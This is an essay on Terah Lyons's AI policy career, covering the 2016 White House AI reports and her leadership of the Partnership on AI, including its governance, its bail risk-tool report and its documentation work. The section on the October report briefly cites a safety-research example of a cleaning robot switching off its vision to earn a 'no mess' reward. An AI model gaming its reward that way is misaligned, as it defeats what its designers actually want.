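# Terah Lyons: a career in AI policy, from the White House to the Partnership on AI and JPMorganChase

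## Education and the White House, to 2017

Terah Lyons is an American specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. She graduated from Harvard in 2014 and in 2015 joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where she worked on the Obama administration's first reports on AI. She left in 2017 and held a fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation. That October she became founding executive director of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that large technology companies had announced in September 2016 and whose members also include civil society groups and universities. She was still in that post when she appeared on the podcast Intel on AI (2021) in January 2021, and she left later that year. According to SXSW EDU's conference biography, *Terah Lyons*, by 2023 she was at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and was an executive in residence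 at the investment firm Zetta Venture Partners. She has led AI policy at the bank JPMorganChase since January 2024.

### OSTP and multistakeholder governance

Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. John Holdren directed it under Obama, and Megan Smith was US Chief Technology Officer, a post within OSTP that Obama created. In *Exit Memo*, Holdren and Smith (2017) described the office's job as advising the president and his senior staff, keeping policy across the executive branch in line with sound science, and directing federal research money to where it does the most good. The Chief Technology Officer's staff, where Lyons was a policy adviser, did the same for data, technology and innovation. The office advises and coordinates, while the Department of Transportation and its agencies write any binding federal rules for drones or cars.

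OSTP's director also manages the National Science and Technology Council, where federal departments coordinate their science policy. Lyons did most of her AI work through one of the council's subcommittees.

Multistakeholder governance, a term that applies more to Lyons's later career, means that companies, civil society and academics make norms or recommendations together in a shared body. Such a body usually cannot compel anyone, so its influence depends on whether its members do what they have agreed. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, called the Partnership on AI a "multi-stakeholder body" before a House subcommittee. In her White House work, by contrast, companies and academics gave their views, and then officials decided what to write.

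### Harvard and Cape Town

Lyons earned her Harvard degree in Social Studies, focusing on network theory and complex systems. Her senior thesis, *Social Networks and Shibboleths*, was about gender diversity and stratification in elite corporate leadership. She later advised on diversity in the technology industry at OSTP, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Terah Lyons*, the fullest of her biographies.

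As a student, she also worked as a research analyst for David Gergen, who advised four presidents, at the Harvard Kennedy School's Center for Public Leadership. The Skoll Foundation says she studied leadership and US politics in that role, and that she also worked for a time with Amy Kaslow on economic reconstruction, poverty, conflict and genocide.

In 2012 Lyons, then a Harvard undergraduate, won support to study at the University of Cambridge for a summer. This was almost certainly the Thouron Prize, which sends undergraduates from Harvard and a few other American universities to a summer programme at Cambridge. Accounts of her career also call it the Thouron Award, a separate honour that pays for graduate study and exchanges students between the University of Pennsylvania and British universities.

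After Harvard, Lyons was a fellow of its School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, based in Cape Town. The evidence for this comes only from biographies by the Skoll Foundation and the Washington think tank CNAS (*Terah Lyons*), which use almost the same words. Neither describes what she did there.

### The OSTP portfolio

Lyons worked on AI at OSTP. According to the Skoll Foundation, she also oversaw robotics policy, led the White House side of the effort to bring civil and commercial drones into US airspace, and advised on federal policy for automated vehicles.

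The federal government issued policies on both drones and automated vehicles while she was there. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the first of the two AI reports she worked on, includes a case study of the two fields. A Federal Aviation Administration rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 allowed widespread non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds for the first time. The flights had to be in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. On 20 September the administration released a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states.

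Transport regulators produced these, and Holdren and Smith describe OSTP's contribution to such rules as technical input. So "led" must mean that Lyons led the coordination from the White House. Her biography is the only evidence of how large her part in the drone work was.

### The Future of AI Initiative

Her AI work is much better documented. On 3 May 2016 the White House announced a set of actions that became the Future of AI Initiative, a programme of workshops, public comment and reports. Lyons later said on a podcast by the accounting firm EY that Obama took a personal interest in AI (EY, 2018).

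OSTP chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence the same month. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including Defense, the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the president's staff. It was to track the technology's progress in government, industry and abroad, coordinate federal use of it, and advise on policy. According to the official staff list, the co-chairs were Ed Felten, the Deputy US Chief Technology Officer, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lyons was executive secretary.

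In October, Lyons told Federal News Network (2016) that, short of a total restructuring of government, interagency bodies "work really well as a stopgap measure". She also defended the committee's long membership list, arguing that agencies without a science mission, such as Social Security and Veterans Affairs, could use AI to serve people better, and that nearly every agency ought to care about it.

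The Office of Science and Technology Policy then sought public comment. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in the Federal Register on 27 June, asked for answers of up to 2,000 words by 22 July. The eleven topics included law and governance, safety and control, economic effects, research gaps, and useful training data. The request named Lyons as the recipient of faxed and mailed responses and as the contact for questions.

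Meanwhile OSTP was holding workshops with universities and other partners:

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
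| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The June notice listed four workshops, and the October list added a fifth, a session at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit in Palo Alto. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington event online.

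OSTP received 161 responses to its request from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them in a post on 6 September, as a readable document and a machine-readable data file. The National Science and Technology Council later reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time, and that agencies should adapt existing rules instead. This consensus is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the respondents were volunteers who had heard about a Federal Register notice and answered it within a month, and some were companies that new rules would have constrained.

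### The October report

The council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, together with a separate strategic plan for federal AI research. The report made 23 recommendations, and its approach to regulation was close to what the commenters wanted. It advised officials to weigh the risks that AI removes from an already regulated product, such as a car, against those it adds, and then to check whether existing rules cover the new risks. Officials should amend rules that fall short, and look for ways to lower the cost where compliance would slow a useful innovation. The report did not propose a general AI law or an AI regulator.

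Many of the other recommendations were about the government's own competence. Agencies should put technical experts in senior positions when they regulate AI products, release more data for training AI systems and share good practice. The government should fund basic and long-term research, because private firms that pay for it cannot capture most of its benefits. It should also track AI progress at home and abroad, and industry should tell it when important milestones are near.

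The council was more pointed about fairness. Speakers at the workshops had repeatedly raised risk assessment tools, software that scores a defendant's likelihood of reoffending or missing court, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found evidence of racial bias in one of them. The council stressed that a system can be biased even if its programmer is not, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a model to spot false names. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to treat unique names as likely to be false. A small ethnic minority with its own first names will have more unique names in the data because it has fewer members, so the model will wrongly reject more of them.

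The council recommended that federal agencies using AI in consequential decisions about individuals rely on evidence to verify that the systems work and are fair. It also recommended that agencies giving states and cities grants for such systems review the grant terms, so that the products are transparent enough and supported by evidence. The grant recommendation probably had more potential than most of the others, because courts and police forces are largely state and local, and funding is one of the few ways the federal government can influence them.

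The council gave about a page to general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that such a system was at least decades away. Holdren and Smith, in their covering letter, called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council also discussed the fear that machines might improve themselves beyond human control, and concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

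The council argued for this in two steps. First, the right policies for the near and medium term are almost the same whether or not the fears are justified. Second, the best way to prepare for speculative risks is to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some longer-term research. The whole argument depends on the first step, which the council asserted without working through a case. That step would be wrong if some measure, such as limits on training very powerful systems, were worth taking early only if general AI is coming.

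The timeline was also less settled than the council's covering letter made it seem. The letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" by 2036, which already looks overconfident, because elsewhere the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least even odds of it by 2040. The council did hedge. Its recommendations on milestones were meant to give warning, and it worried that competition might push commercial laboratories into secrecy and make progress harder to follow. It also took nearer-term safety seriously, quoting at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that might learn to switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess.

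A week after publication, on 19 October, a reporter from Federal News Network asked Lyons how the White House would measure progress. "I don't know the answer to that," she said, adding that it depended on the direction the technology took. She suggested looking for better services, agencies doing more of what they exist to do, and lower costs to taxpayers. The recommendations are weak on this point, because most of them ask somebody to explore, consider or prioritise something, and it is hard to say when an agency has finished doing that. Lyons was more definite about money, saying that the government was spending about $1 billion a year on AI research and that she expected the figure to rise. The council put 2015 spending at roughly $1.1 billion, excluding classified work.

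### The December report

The council did set a deadline for one recommendation, asking for a second report, on automation and jobs, by the end of the year. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) came out on 20 December, after Donald Trump had won the election.

Estimates of the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent, depending on the method. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford asked experts whether AI could take over whole occupations, and estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Because most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate, they concluded that many jobs would change but only about 9 percent would be at risk of disappearing. For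 comparison, the White House economists noted that shrinking and closing firms eliminate about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, while other firms create slightly more.

The two studies agree much more closely on who would suffer. The OECD researchers estimated that 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. The president's Council of Economic Advisers sorted the Oxford results by pay and found that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour were exposed to pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The council's text describes these figures as shares of jobs, but its chart labels them as median probabilities of automation. Lower-paid jobs are at greater risk on either reading, but the number of them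 in danger depends on which is correct.

The economists made their own estimate for driving by judging how much of the work a self-driving vehicle could replace in each of six groups of drivers, about 3.7 million jobs in all. They put the share at 80 to 100 percent for heavy trucks but only 30 to 40 percent for school buses, because someone still has to look after the children. In total, they estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs could be lost or substantially changed, more than half of them in heavy trucking. They did not subtract new jobs the technology might create, and they warned that the change could take years or decades.

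The policy advice was to invest in AI, train people for the jobs it leaves or creates, and support workers through the transition. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on retraining and job-search programmes in 2014, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in other OECD countries. A sixfold increase in federal training money would pay to retrain another 2.5 million people a year. The administration also wanted stronger unemployment insurance, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions, and wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Much of this was existing Obama policy, and the White House acknowledged that most of it would matter with or without AI.

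It rejected the idea of replacing the safety net with a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The argument came from a speech by Jason Furman, chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. Furman expected most people to remain employable despite automation, but thought many would lack the skills for the new jobs or fail to find them. He argued that policy should therefore help people gain skills and find jobs, and that a basic income would mean giving up on keeping people in work.

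### Who directed the work

Later biographies give Lyons a bigger role than the official papers do. ChIPs' *Terah Lyons*, a 2018 speaker's biography from a network for women in technology, law and policy, calls her co-director of the Future of AI Initiative, as does the Obama Foundation's *Terah Lyons* from 2023. The Skoll Foundation writes that she "helped establish and direct" it. Stanford HAI's *Terah Lyons* goes furthest, saying she "led policy on AI and emerging technologies" at OSTP.

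The 2016 documents show that Lyons was executive secretary of the subcommittee, that the public's comments were addressed to her, and that she and Felten released the comments together. They do not name a director for the Initiative as a whole, so "co-directed" could be a fair description of how the two shared the work. But the description comes from people who were presenting her to an audience, and its appearance in several similarly worded biographies is not independent confirmation. "Led policy on AI" is harder to accept as it stands, because Felten held the more senior title and co-chaired the subcommittee on which she was secretary.

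In their biographies of Lyons, Stanford and the Obama Foundation also credit the work with producing the first domestic policy strategy on AI. That description is generous, because the October report is a survey with recommendations, and the strategic plan from the same month covers only federal research.

Lyons's part in the December report is less well documented. The heads of five White House offices signed it and credited a team from those offices and the budget office, without naming the staff. The statement that she co-authored it comes from a March 2017 Nextgov interview, *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About*. In the interview she spoke of what "we" had developed, which is consistent with co-authorship but does not show which parts were hers.

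### After the White House

Lyons gave her fullest public account of the second report's purpose in the Nextgov interview. She said the consultation behind the first report had convinced officials that automation needed its own study, and they wrote the second for their successors. She called it "a sort of layup to this incoming administration".

Lyons was not confident that anyone would take it. The new White House had not appointed a director of OSTP, a Chief Technology Officer or a chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and she could not see the issue as "a priority for them at all" until it had technical and economic talent in place. Vacancies two months into a presidency are weak evidence, but her worry about OSTP was well founded, as the director's post stayed empty until January 2019.

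Lyons was cautious about basic income for practical reasons, which differed from Furman's. Finland had just begun an experiment, and she thought such theories needed pilots before any government adopted them widely. A good result in Finland might not carry over to the United States, with its federal system and more diverse population. Unlike Furman's argument, hers left room for a change of mind if the trials went well. In the meantime, she wanted companies to retrain their own workers, and academics and firms to pay closer attention to how automation might affect parts of the country they tended to overlook.

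By mid-2017, Lyons was a Technology Policy Fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. She stayed a few months and, according to ChIPs, went from Mozilla to PAI.

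## Setting up the Partnership on AI, 2017–2018

The Partnership on AI was a year old when Lyons took it over in October 2017. It had 32 member organisations, called Partners, and no executive director. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had announced it on 28 September 2016 as a nonprofit that would work out good practice in AI and explain the technology to the public. Its first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, according to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016).

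### Why rival companies founded it

The founders were competitors, and they gave several reasons for cooperating. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote that AI's potential depended on public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion as well as on algorithms and data. He also hoped to break down barriers between the companies' AI teams. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, gave a more commercial reason, saying in a prepared statement to Fortune (2016) that the group would "improve customer trust and benefit society". Kaufman (2016), in *Tech Behemoths Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, thought the companies were also worried that governments might regulate them.

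All of these could be true at once. If one company's product hurts people, customers may start to distrust its rivals' products too, so every firm gains something from shared standards. Shared standards may also persuade legislators to put off regulation. To the extent that the companies wanted that delay, they had a reason to prefer standards they already met, so it mattered who else had a vote.

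The founders' press release, which appears in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), promised to invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board. In January 2017 Apple formally joined and six outsiders took seats. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* lists them:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory
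- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of AI
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, Obama's former chief economist, by then at the Peterson Institute

They had the same voting rights as the companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple, OpenAI Join 'Partnership On AI' Consortium*.

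Some later accounts obscure this order of events. The Partnership on AI later described itself as created by a coalition of companies, civil society organisations and universities, and CNAS's biography of Lyons lists the ACLU, OpenAI and the MacArthur Foundation among the founders. The 2016 announcements name only the companies. By the time the other organisations joined, the companies had already chosen the group's purpose and issued its first ethical standards.

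In May 2017 the Partnership on AI added 22 members, among them Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. After a two-day retreat in Chicago, the board also announced plans for working groups, a fellowship for people at nonprofits, a prize for research papers and a series of "grand challenges". Benjamin Romano, in Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017), wondered how much influence the nonprofits would have on issues that affected the companies' business interests. The partnership was still looking for an executive director.

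### The appointment

The Partnership on AI (PAI) announced Lyons's appointment in October 2017 and welcomed 21 more Partners the same day. Her immediate tasks were to form a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, set priorities within each of PAI's subject areas, and establish the working groups that would study and formulate best practices. The board and the Partners' representatives met in Berlin the following week to begin this work.

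The announcements of May and October 2017 show how the membership had grown, if Google and DeepMind count separately:

| Joined | Companies | Nonprofits and universities |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2017 | 7 | 3 |
| May 2017 | 8 | 14 |
| October 2017 | 4 | 17 |
| Total | 19 | 34 |

The October intake reduced companies' share of the membership from nearly half to just over a third. The new members included Amnesty International, the free-expression group Article 19, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects.

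Lyons published an essay on Medium around the time she started, and Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* quotes it at length. She wrote that algorithms were already helping to make medical diagnoses, set car insurance premiums and score criminal defendants, but that the ability to measure the consequences was "still immature". A year earlier she had been unable to tell a reporter how the White House would measure progress on AI, and she now thought the whole field had the same difficulty.

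### How PAI was meant to work

PAI organised its work around six "thematic pillars":

- safety-critical AI, meaning systems in areas such as healthcare and transport where mistakes can kill
- fair, transparent and accountable AI
- AI, labour and the economy
- collaboration between people and AI systems
- AI's influence on society, including privacy, democracy and human rights
- AI for social good

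By April 2018 the first three pillars had Working Groups, the committees in which volunteers from Partner organisations would do most of the work. Partners chose which groups to join. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for example, had joined PAI to work on safety-critical AI (Oxford Martin School, *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission*, 2017). Each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit. More than 120 people from the Partners were taking part, and Lyons expected groups for the other three pillars to follow soon.

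The board followed the same principle, with equal numbers from for-profit and nonprofit members. If it voted by simple majority, neither group could pass a decision that the other unanimously opposed. Such a board is better at stopping bad standards than at adopting ones that would cost the companies money.

The split was also by legal form, which only roughly indicates whose interests a member represents. The nonprofit side included OpenAI, which built AI systems, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers. The ACLU was the board member that most clearly represented people affected by AI systems.

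Funding was less evenly balanced than votes. The six large technology companies supported PAI at the start with multi-year grants. PAI treats its main corporate funding as charitable gifts for general running costs, so that a donor cannot fund or steer a particular project. The rule is sensible, but a company that dislikes PAI's general direction can still decline to renew its grant.

Taking part was also easier for some members than for others. A large company can easily lend an employee to a committee, but a small charity may have nobody to spare, so small charities could make less use of their equal seats until they got help. Lyons acknowledged the problem in her testimony and wrote that PAI was developing "a full program of support and capacity-building" for civil society groups. She gave no budget or date for it, almost a year after the board had announced its nonprofit fellowship.

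### The case she made to Congress

Lyons gave her fullest account of PAI on 18 April 2018, when she testified before the House Subcommittee on Information Technology. The hearing was the last of three that the subcommittee held on what the government's role in AI should be. The transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018) lists the other witnesses as Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Ben Buchanan of Harvard.

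The central argument of Lyons's written testimony is that if a "gulf" opens between the organisations developing AI and the people it affects, "we will both limit progress and cause harm". She added that every member of PAI had accepted this premise on joining.

Data contain hidden assumptions, and designers add their own. Developers who never hear from the people affected may not notice that a system is excluding some group from jobs or financial services.

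The claim about progress depends on trust, which, according to Lyons's supporting material, is critical to the adoption of AI. This half of the argument is weaker because an employer or a court can adopt a system without the consent of the people it scores. Those people's distrust will slow adoption only if they have some power over the employer or court.

Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked why more companies did not use techniques that protect personal data. Buchanan replied that the techniques take great skill, but also that some companies want to collect and see the data because their business model depends on it. Discussion among Partners can help when developers do not understand how their work affects people, but it is much less useful when they understand and profit from it.

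PAI responded to worries about company influence by stressing its independence. Lyons wrote that it would make its own decisions, to which Partners would "collectively contribute but never individually dictate". That promise ruled out control by any one company, but a group of companies with the same interest could still get its way. Lyons also wrote that PAI's activities were "deliberately determined by its Partners", which is hard to reconcile with full independence. The most natural reading is that Partners would choose the subjects and contribute to the work, while PAI would decide what to conclude.

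She told the subcommittee that PAI was not a lobbying organisation, repeating a promise its founders had made in 2016. She also listed policy recommendations among the things PAI might produce, along with research, standards and codes of conduct. These statements are consistent if lobbying means pressing for or against particular bills. The pledge covered only PAI, and its corporate members remained free to lobby.

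### What she asked for and what she left open

Lyons asked Congress to support conversations among people with different interests and expertise, to use PAI as a source of advice, and to tell PAI whether it was working on the right subjects. She did not propose a law, a regulator or a budget. When the chairman, Will Hurd, asked each witness what Congress should do next, she asked for more such hearings and more exchange between people who build technology and people who govern it. Clark, by contrast, wanted the government to measure AI's progress and run competitions, and Shapiro wanted national goals and a focus on AI in federal purchasing.

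Darrell Issa, a California Republican, suggested a safe harbour, a rule limiting the legal liability of companies that follow recognised best practices. Such a rule could have given companies a legal incentive to follow the recommendations of a voluntary body like PAI. Lyons had no comment on safe harbours specifically, but said that best practices were important and that the policy community had to help write them. Buchanan warned that people might agree on practices that were far from the best and then think their work was done. His worry applies especially to a body in which the companies seeking protection hold half the board.

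Lyons named no penalty for Partners that ignored PAI's recommendations and no procedure for checking whether they had. PAI's members shared eight tenets, but these are broad. Three commit members to "seek", "work" or "strive" towards something, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken them, and two only state beliefs. Lyons told Hurd that turning the tenets into something developers could practise was still "a central project" for PAI.

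She came closest to answering this in her opening statement, where she hoped to give policymakers and the public the information they needed to "hold technologists accountable". The pressure would then have to come from outside. That could work if PAI published facts that its members would rather keep quiet, but she did not promise that PAI would do so.

Some of this vagueness arose because Lyons had been in the job for only six months. When Hurd asked whether software should help decide which prisoners to release, she replied that PAI had not yet formed a position, and that any discussion must consider the communities affected. PAI's members disagreed about when more general AI would arrive. Lyons guessed that it was "probably decades" away, similar to the estimate in the 2016 White House report.

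Hurd and Kelly ended the series that September with a 15-page report, *Rise of the machines* (2018).

### Diversity among developers

Lyons spoke about the lack of diversity in AI at a New York Times conference in February 2018. The newspaper put "dismal" in quotation marks in its title for the video.

MIT Technology Review's *The AI World Will Listen to These Women in 2018* (2018) cited an estimate by the researcher Hanna Wallach that women made up 13.5 percent of people working in machine learning. Women were about 20 percent of engineers at Google and Facebook, two of PAI's founders. The magazine presented Lyons as one of several women leading new AI organisations, alongside the heads of AI Now and AI4ALL, which runs summer schools for under-represented students.

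She explained at the April hearing why the makeup of the workforce matters. She said bias can enter through the data and through the algorithms, which raises the question of who builds them and how representative those developers are. It can also appear in the results, when a system does the most harm to vulnerable communities that had no part in developing it. On this account, hiring a wider range of developers directly addresses only one source of bias. A mixed team may be quicker to see that a fraud detector is rejecting people with unusual names, as in the example from the 2016 White House report, but it still has to find better data or change the model. Clark suggested testing a system on the least-represented people in the population it will serve, which would usefully complement broader hiring.

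PAI had little direct power over any of this. It did not hire its members' engineers, and its tenets set no standard for whom members should employ. But Lyons could keep raising the subject with the companies.

### The security task force

Lyons also joined the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) launched it on 15 March 2018 to examine how the United States should respond to the security challenges of AI. Its chairs were Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Its members included executives from the defence contractor BAE Systems and the network equipment maker Cisco, as well as Ed Felten, Lyons's former White House colleague (CNAS, 2018).

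The Pentagon wanted the technology industry's help with AI, but Metz (2018) wrote in *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.* that it was unclear whether the companies' employees would agree to give it. This made Lyons an interesting choice for PAI, whose members included both large technology companies and human rights groups. One of PAI's tenets opposed AI that would violate human rights or international conventions, but it still allowed a good deal of military work.

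CNAS listed her on its AI and national security task force under PAI's name, but PAI had few, if any, agreed positions for her to represent. The task force continued until 2023, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*. The membership list is evidence that she had a seat, but not of what she contributed.

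## The Partnership's work, its critics and Lyons's departure, 2019–2021

In April 2018 Lyons told a House subcommittee that PAI had not decided whether software should help choose which prisoners to release. A year later PAI published its position on a closely related question, whether courts should use such software to hold people before trial. Before she left in January 2021, PAI also started a project on documenting machine learning systems, helped run a contest to detect fake videos and launched a public database of AI failures. PAI staff and people from Partner organisations are the named authors. Lyons ran the organisation and defended it when a human rights group resigned.

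### Risk assessment tools

The Partnership on AI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* on 26 April 2019. It was PAI's first research report, according to VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*. Senate Bill 10, a California law that would end cash bail and require courts to use risk assessment tools when deciding whom to hold before trial, prompted the report. PAI's staff wrote it with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 Partners, and warned readers not to take it as the view of any one of them.

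PAI set ten minimum requirements for anyone who builds or uses such a tool:

1. Train it on data that measure the intended outcome.
2. Measure and reduce statistical bias.
3. Keep predictions of different outcomes separate.
4. Make the predictions, and the reasons for them, easy to interpret.
5. Show how uncertain each prediction is.
6. Train the people who will use it.
7. Make sure it reflects policy goals that policymakers have chosen.
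8. Open its design and training data to outside researchers.
9. Keep records that let defendants check and challenge a score.
10. Audit it after deployment and publish the results.

Some of these are much harder to meet than they look. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the available data mostly show arrests and convictions. Police arrest black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. A tool trained on arrest data will therefore partly predict what the police do. PAI knew of no tool whose makers had properly corrected for this.

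Leaving race out of the data does not remove the bias. In PAI's example from car insurance, people who often drive to parties drive at night and have more accidents, so a model based only on driving times will also charge more to people who work night shifts. In criminal justice, a question about whether police have ever arrested a defendant's friends can similarly stand in for race.

Fairness also has several definitions, and they conflict. Suppose a tool sorts defendants from two groups of 100 people into a high-risk class, where 60 percent go on to reoffend, and a low-risk class, where 20 percent do. If those rates hold in both groups, a score means the same thing in each, a property called calibration. Now suppose the tool labels 50 people in the first group high risk, but only 20 in the second. In the first group, 60 people will not reoffend, and the tool has labelled 20 of them (33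 percent) high risk. In the second, it has wrongly labelled 8 of 72 (11 percent). With real criminal justice data, it is generally impossible to equalise both calibration and this error rate across groups, so somebody has to choose between them. PAI treated that choice as a matter of law, policy and ethics as well as statistics.

Judges can misread even a sound risk score. PAI cited a study of one pretrial tool in which only 35 percent of defendants at the top level missed court or faced a new arrest, whereas a judge might naturally assume that the top level of a five-point scale means a risk of 80 to 100 percent.

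PAI concluded that courts should not detain anyone on a score alone, without a prompt individual hearing. Given how many people the United States locks up, it thought that using scores to release more people automatically might be reasonable, provided the tools addressed the same concerns about bias and accountability. It also told legislators to compare the tools with other possible reforms wherever they could, since a tool that improved on cash bail might still be worse than another reform.

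In its press release *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the Partnership on AI (PAI) advised policymakers either to avoid using the tools in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to meet the ten requirements. PAI believed that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten, so in practice it was advising policymakers to stop using the tools for these decisions for the time being. PAI left open whether a better tool might one day justify detention without a hearing, because its partners could not agree.

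This allowed people with very different aims to welcome the report. Logan Koepke of the policy group Upturn, which had criticised California's proposed rules, said that to the group's knowledge no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements. Four days later Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, also endorsed PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). The statement still recommended validated tools as a way to reduce racial bias in court, and did not mention PAI's judgement that no existing tool would meet the requirements.

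Californians rejected Senate Bill 10 in a referendum in November 2020, so it never took effect. PAI deserves little credit for this, because the bail bond industry had paid for the repeal campaign to defend cash bail. Other courts and the federal prison system kept using risk assessment tools.

### Documenting machine learning

PAI's documentation project, ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles), had a less divisive subject. It began from a gap between principle and practice, which two PAI staff members described in *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019). Of 50 published statements of AI principles, 47 mentioned transparency, but organisations had no shared idea of what it required. Researchers had proposed templates for describing a dataset or a model, and these templates ranged from one page to more than ten.

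Raji and Yang wanted to combine these into common guidance. They compared the finished document to a nutrition label, with details such as where the data came from and what the system is for. They also valued the work of writing it, because it makes a team think about risks at each stage of development.

PAI would collect public comments on each draft, and a steering committee of 30 people from Partner organisations would approve new versions by "rough consensus", a method that internet standards bodies use. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab would help gather views from people affected by AI systems whom developers seldom consult. This was a practical attempt to close the gap Lyons had described to Congress. Agreement was easier on documentation than on detention, because a company can document a product without having to stop selling it.

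The project continued after she left. Tanjaya (2024) reports in *Documentation for Better Transparency*, a PAI publication, that the White House cited the guidance in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. PAI also tested it with the UN's humanitarian coordination office, the financial software company Intuit and Biologit, a drug safety start-up. Staff in all three pilots often said that keeping documents up to date was a problem. They rated the time it took as high and the financial cost as low.

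One Biologit employee said the company created most documents ad hoc or "often long after a release". Documents written after a release are too late to influence the design, which was half their purpose. Three pilots are also a modest result for a project meant to set an industry norm, although other organisations may have used the guidance without PAI's help.

### Manipulated media

In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft, PAI and academics from several universities launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises videos altered with AI. The contest had a training set of 115,000 videos and $1 million in prizes, according to Meta, Facebook's parent company. The winning model was only about 65 percent accurate on a hidden test set, according to Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its deepfake detection challenge*.

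PAI had already argued that software would not be enough. In March 2020, *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, by a PAI staff member (Leibowicz, 2020), set out six lessons that PAI and its media steering committee had drawn from the contest, and emphasised coordination among the organisations involved. PAI returned to the subject in July with *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, after Twitter had labelled one of Donald Trump's tweets as manipulated media. The contest results support PAI's view, because a detector that makes so many mistakes cannot be a platform's only basis for labelling videos.

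In February 2023, two years after Lyons left, PAI published a framework for the responsible use of synthetic media. Its first supporters included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. The 2026 menu on PAI's *AI Incident Database* page lists neither media integrity nor ABOUT ML among the research areas, but PAI may only have reorganised its website.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, who represented the XPRIZE Foundation at PAI, wanted AI to have a shared database of accidents and near misses like those that helped make flying safer. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept making the same mistakes because nobody had a common record of them. PAI launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020 with more than 1,000 published reports.

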